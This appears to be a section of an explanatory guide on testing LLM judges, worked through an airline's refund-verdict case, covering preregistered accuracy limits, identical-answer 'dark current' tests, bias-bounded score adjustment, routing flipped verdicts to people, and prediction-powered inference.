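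### Setting the limits beforehand

It is tempting to call a loss of 5 points acceptable after seeing it. The International Network considers preregistration best practice, which means agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before testing the model. The airline could write down limits such as these:

- At most 1 percent of the outputs are unreadable.
- On untouched transcripts, the lower end of the interval for accuracy is at least 85 percent.
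- In each main comparison, the upper end of the interval for lost accuracy is below 5 points.
- No language or type of request falls below a minimum accuracy of its own.

The third limit is stricter than it looks. A measured loss of 5 points fails it because the interval extends to 8.8 points. With 35 flips in 300 cases, the airline would have to measure a loss of about one point or less to pass. If the result is too uncertain, the airline should test more cases rather than loosen the limit.

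The limits should depend on how much harm errors would do. For an airline that relies on 10,000 verdicts a month, a 5-point drop in accuracy means 500 more wrong verdicts each month. That may be tolerable if the judge only compares two versions of an assistant, but not if each verdict decides a refund.

### Testing the judge on identical answers

Ordinary test cases may not reveal that a judge finds differences where there are none. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes a datasheet for judges, like those for measuring instruments. Dark current is the signal that a light sensor produces in darkness. For a judge, it is the share of verdicts that favour one answer when both are empty, contain only spaces or are identical. The judge is allowed to call a tie, so any preference is an error.

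In the first version of the paper, Llama-3.1-8B stated a preference in two thirds of 120 such calls, while Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B never did. Many of these calls were repeats, because the 40 with empty answers all used one prompt and the 40 with only spaces all used another.

Usami and colleagues also built 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. They showed each pair in both orders and sorted the false preferences into types. A stable preference follows the answer when the order changes, and a positional one stays with the first or second place. In percent:

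| Judge | Verdicts that weren't ties | Pairs with a stable preference | Pairs with a positional preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2 | 45.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

Showing each pair in both orders would expose almost all of Llama's false preferences but only about half of Qwen2.5-14B's, because the rest consistently favour some feature of the wording. A tester who counted only missed ties would rate these two judges equally bad. Qwen2.5-32B mostly called a tie in at least one of the two orders.

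A judge that always declares a tie would do well on a test that measures only false preferences, so the datasheet also measures whether the judge can detect real differences. For ten tasks with five requirements each, the researchers wrote answers that met between zero and five requirements. Each better answer contained everything in the one below it. When two answers differed by one requirement, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better one 94 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B did so 61 percent of the time.

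A stricter instruction to call ties removed all of Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences on the equal pairs. On pairs that differed by one requirement, it also cut correct verdicts from 94 to 50 percent, and every lost verdict became a tie. The model still easily detected differences of five requirements. If the airline tells its judge to ignore small differences, it has to check that the judge doesn't also ignore a refund in the wrong form.

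The paper's first version concluded that a stricter prompt changes only the judge's threshold for stating a preference, not its ability to tell answers apart. The revised version withdraws the claim that this ability is unchanged. It also replaces the constructed answers with 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a collection of prompts with better and worse answers, and sets separate limits for readable output, identical answers and real differences. Both judges met the limit for identical answers, but neither chose the better answer often enough under the strict instruction. Even zero errors on 102 identical pairs is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.9 percent.

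In a larger study with 485 tasks, one judge passed the overall limits but, with the strict prompt, scored only 0.377 on the tasks about following precise instructions. Another model failed because the program that read its verdicts rejected 211 of 612 outputs that had formatting marks around them. The program rejected 188 of 306 outputs with the neutral instruction and at most 23 of 306 with the strict one. If the airline dropped unreadable outputs and compared only the rest, a difference in formatting could look like a difference in judgement.

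The datasheet's early tests used only short, artificial answers, and none of its tests compares judges with people's verdicts on pairs of different answers that are equally good. The airline can quickly supplement its main test by putting the same reply in both positions for 100 of its transcripts and counting how often the judge picks a winner, provided that the output format allows a tie.

### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

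The tests described so far measure the effects of irrelevant changes. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, try to put a mathematical limit on these effects by adjusting the judge's scores.

Let *f(D)* be the list of scores for a batch of answers *D*. Let *D′* be the same batch after a random change to one item that shouldn't matter, such as a new layout. The judge's sensitivity is

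*S* = √(average of ‖*f(D)* − *f(D′)*‖²)

where the double bars measure the distance between two lists of scores. If *M* is the judge after the adjustment, the guarantee is

probability that ‖*M(D)* − *M(D′)*‖ > *τ* is at most *δ*

Here *τ* is the largest change the user will tolerate and *δ* is the accepted chance of exceeding it. The method first pulls all the scores towards a central value:

new score = *α* × old score + (1 − *α*) × centre

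It then adds random noise. The guarantee requires *αS*√(2/*δ*) to be smaller than *τ*. With *δ* at 0.01 and *τ* at 0.5, *αS* has to be below about 0.035. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.35 would need its scores compressed to less than about a tenth of their original spread.

In Feuer and colleagues' method, the compression is mainly what reduces the effect of bias, although they describe the noise as the means of doing so. Their theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum above zero, so the guarantee would hold with almost none. They also point out that less noise preserves more of the signal.

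Compressing the scores doesn't correct the ranking. Suppose the better reply scores 4.0 and the other 3.6, and a new layout lowers the better reply's score to 3.5, so the worse reply wins. If the airline compresses all scores to a tenth of their distance from 3, the original scores become 3.10 and 3.06, and the new layout lowers the first to 3.05. That change is within a tolerance of 0.5, but the worse reply still wins. Giving every reply a 3 would satisfy the guarantee perfectly. The guarantee is more useful when the size of a score matters, as in a training system that adjusts a model more strongly after a higher score.

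The researchers tested four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark with 500 difficult user requests. The adjusted scores kept 61 to 99 percent correlation with the judges' original rankings, but this doesn't show whether those rankings were correct. The strength of the guarantee in these tests is unclear, because the paper gives *τ* as 0.5 in the abstract and 0.05 in the description of the experiments.

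The guarantee holds only if the random changes represent the bias of interest and the estimate of *S* is large enough. A small sample of changes can underestimate *S*, which would make the true chance of failure higher than *δ*. The method covers an unknown bias only if its effect is no larger than those measured. If the airline measured layout changes alone, the guarantee wouldn't cover a larger loss from moving the voucher message to the middle of the transcript. The guarantee also applies only to the batch that the airline tested, and Feuer and colleagues say that it doesn't cover accuracy.

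They compare their method with an earlier one, *Trust or Escalate*, which lets a judge abstain or pass a case to a stronger model when its confidence is low. Its guarantee concerns agreement with people:

probability that the judge agrees with people, given that it decides the case, is at least 1 − *ε*

where *ε* is the accepted rate of disagreement. This method needs human labels and works only for pairwise verdicts, which Feuer and colleagues count as disadvantages. The airline has the labels and compares pairs, so this guarantee is closer to what it needs, as long as new cases resemble the labelled ones.

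### Shortening, splitting and restructuring

If the judge is less accurate on long versions than on short ones, regardless of where the evidence appears, the airline should shorten the input. It can remove correspondence about other bookings, or have the model quote the relevant messages and judge from the quotes. This helps only if the selection step rarely loses the evidence. Suppose accuracy is 92 percent on short versions and 87 percent on long ones, and the judge guesses correctly half the time when the evidence is missing. If selection loses the evidence in 8 percent of cases, shortening raises accuracy to 88.6 percent, less than a third of the five-point gain possible with perfect selection. If selection loses the evidence in more than about 12 percent of cases, shortening lowers accuracy.

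Splitting the transcript works well for questions that depend on one part of it, such as whether an agent confirmed the customer's identity. A program can check each part and combine the answers. Splitting works less well for the refund question because the judge could miss a later correction, so the test cases should include some transcripts with later corrections.

If accuracy depends on where the evidence is, restructuring the prompt may work better. The form of payment is probably in the booking system, so the airline could put it in a labelled field right before the two replies. The judge then wouldn't need to find one sentence among 30,000 words. If only the template matters, the airline can choose the one that was most accurate on the drafting cases or combine verdicts from several. Each of these changes creates a new prompt, which the airline needs to test on cases it didn't use to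 choose the change.

Extra reference material can also have mixed effects. In an exploratory test by Usami and colleagues, the judge Qwen3.8 compared two pieces of code while a third, which couldn't win, was also in the prompt. When the first two were equivalent, adding the third reduced correct ties from 100 to 86 percent with the neutral instruction. When one was better, correct choices rose from 92 to 98 percent. The test had only 32 tasks of each kind, but the results are a good reason to check equal and unequal pairs separately after adding a reference answer.

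### Sending cases to people and testing again

People should decide any case where the judge's verdict flips with the order of the replies, its output is unreadable, or the transcript is longer than any in the test. Suppose 80 of 1,000 verdicts flip, and the judge is right on 93 percent of the other 920. If the airline showed the judge the replies in one fixed order and accepted every verdict, the judge would be right on about half of the 80, for an overall accuracy of 89.6 percent. If people decide the 80 and get 98 percent right, overall accuracy rises to 93.4 percent.

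About 64 wrong verdicts remain among the steady ones, and testing for flips can't find them. The airline should also have people check a random sample of steady verdicts and review every case in which an error would do serious harm. RAND found that its automated graders differed from expert scores by 9 to 25 percentage points on average, although the best did as well as a small group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost. This supports using a judge for most cases and keeping experts for the most important ones.

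Human labels can also correct the judge's averages. The International Network mentions a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is

corrected average = judge's average on all cases + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled cases

Suppose the judge prefers version 2 of the assistant in 58 percent of 10,000 conversations. In a random sample of 300 of them, the judge prefers version 2 in 60 percent and people prefer it in 55 percent. Subtracting that 5-point difference from 58 gives a corrected figure of 53 percent. If the judge disagrees with people on a tenth of the sample, the margin of error is just under 4 points either way, compared with nearly 6 for the human labels alone. Version 2 may therefore have no lead, even though the judge's original figure suggested a clear one.

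The airline has to repeat the main test after any change to the model, the prompt or the software that reads the verdicts. Usami and colleagues likewise limit their claims to the exact configurations they tested. The airline should also replace some of the test cases from time to time, because repeated edits can fit the prompt to those particular cases.

A provider may change a model without notice. The International Network warns that a provider may serve the same model in a weaker form, for example with compressed weights or different settings. Running the same 50 cases every week can catch large changes of this kind. If 3 percent of verdicts normally change on a repeat, the airline should expect one or two changed verdicts a week. Six or more would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so they would be a good reason to stop using the judge's verdicts until someone has found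 the cause.
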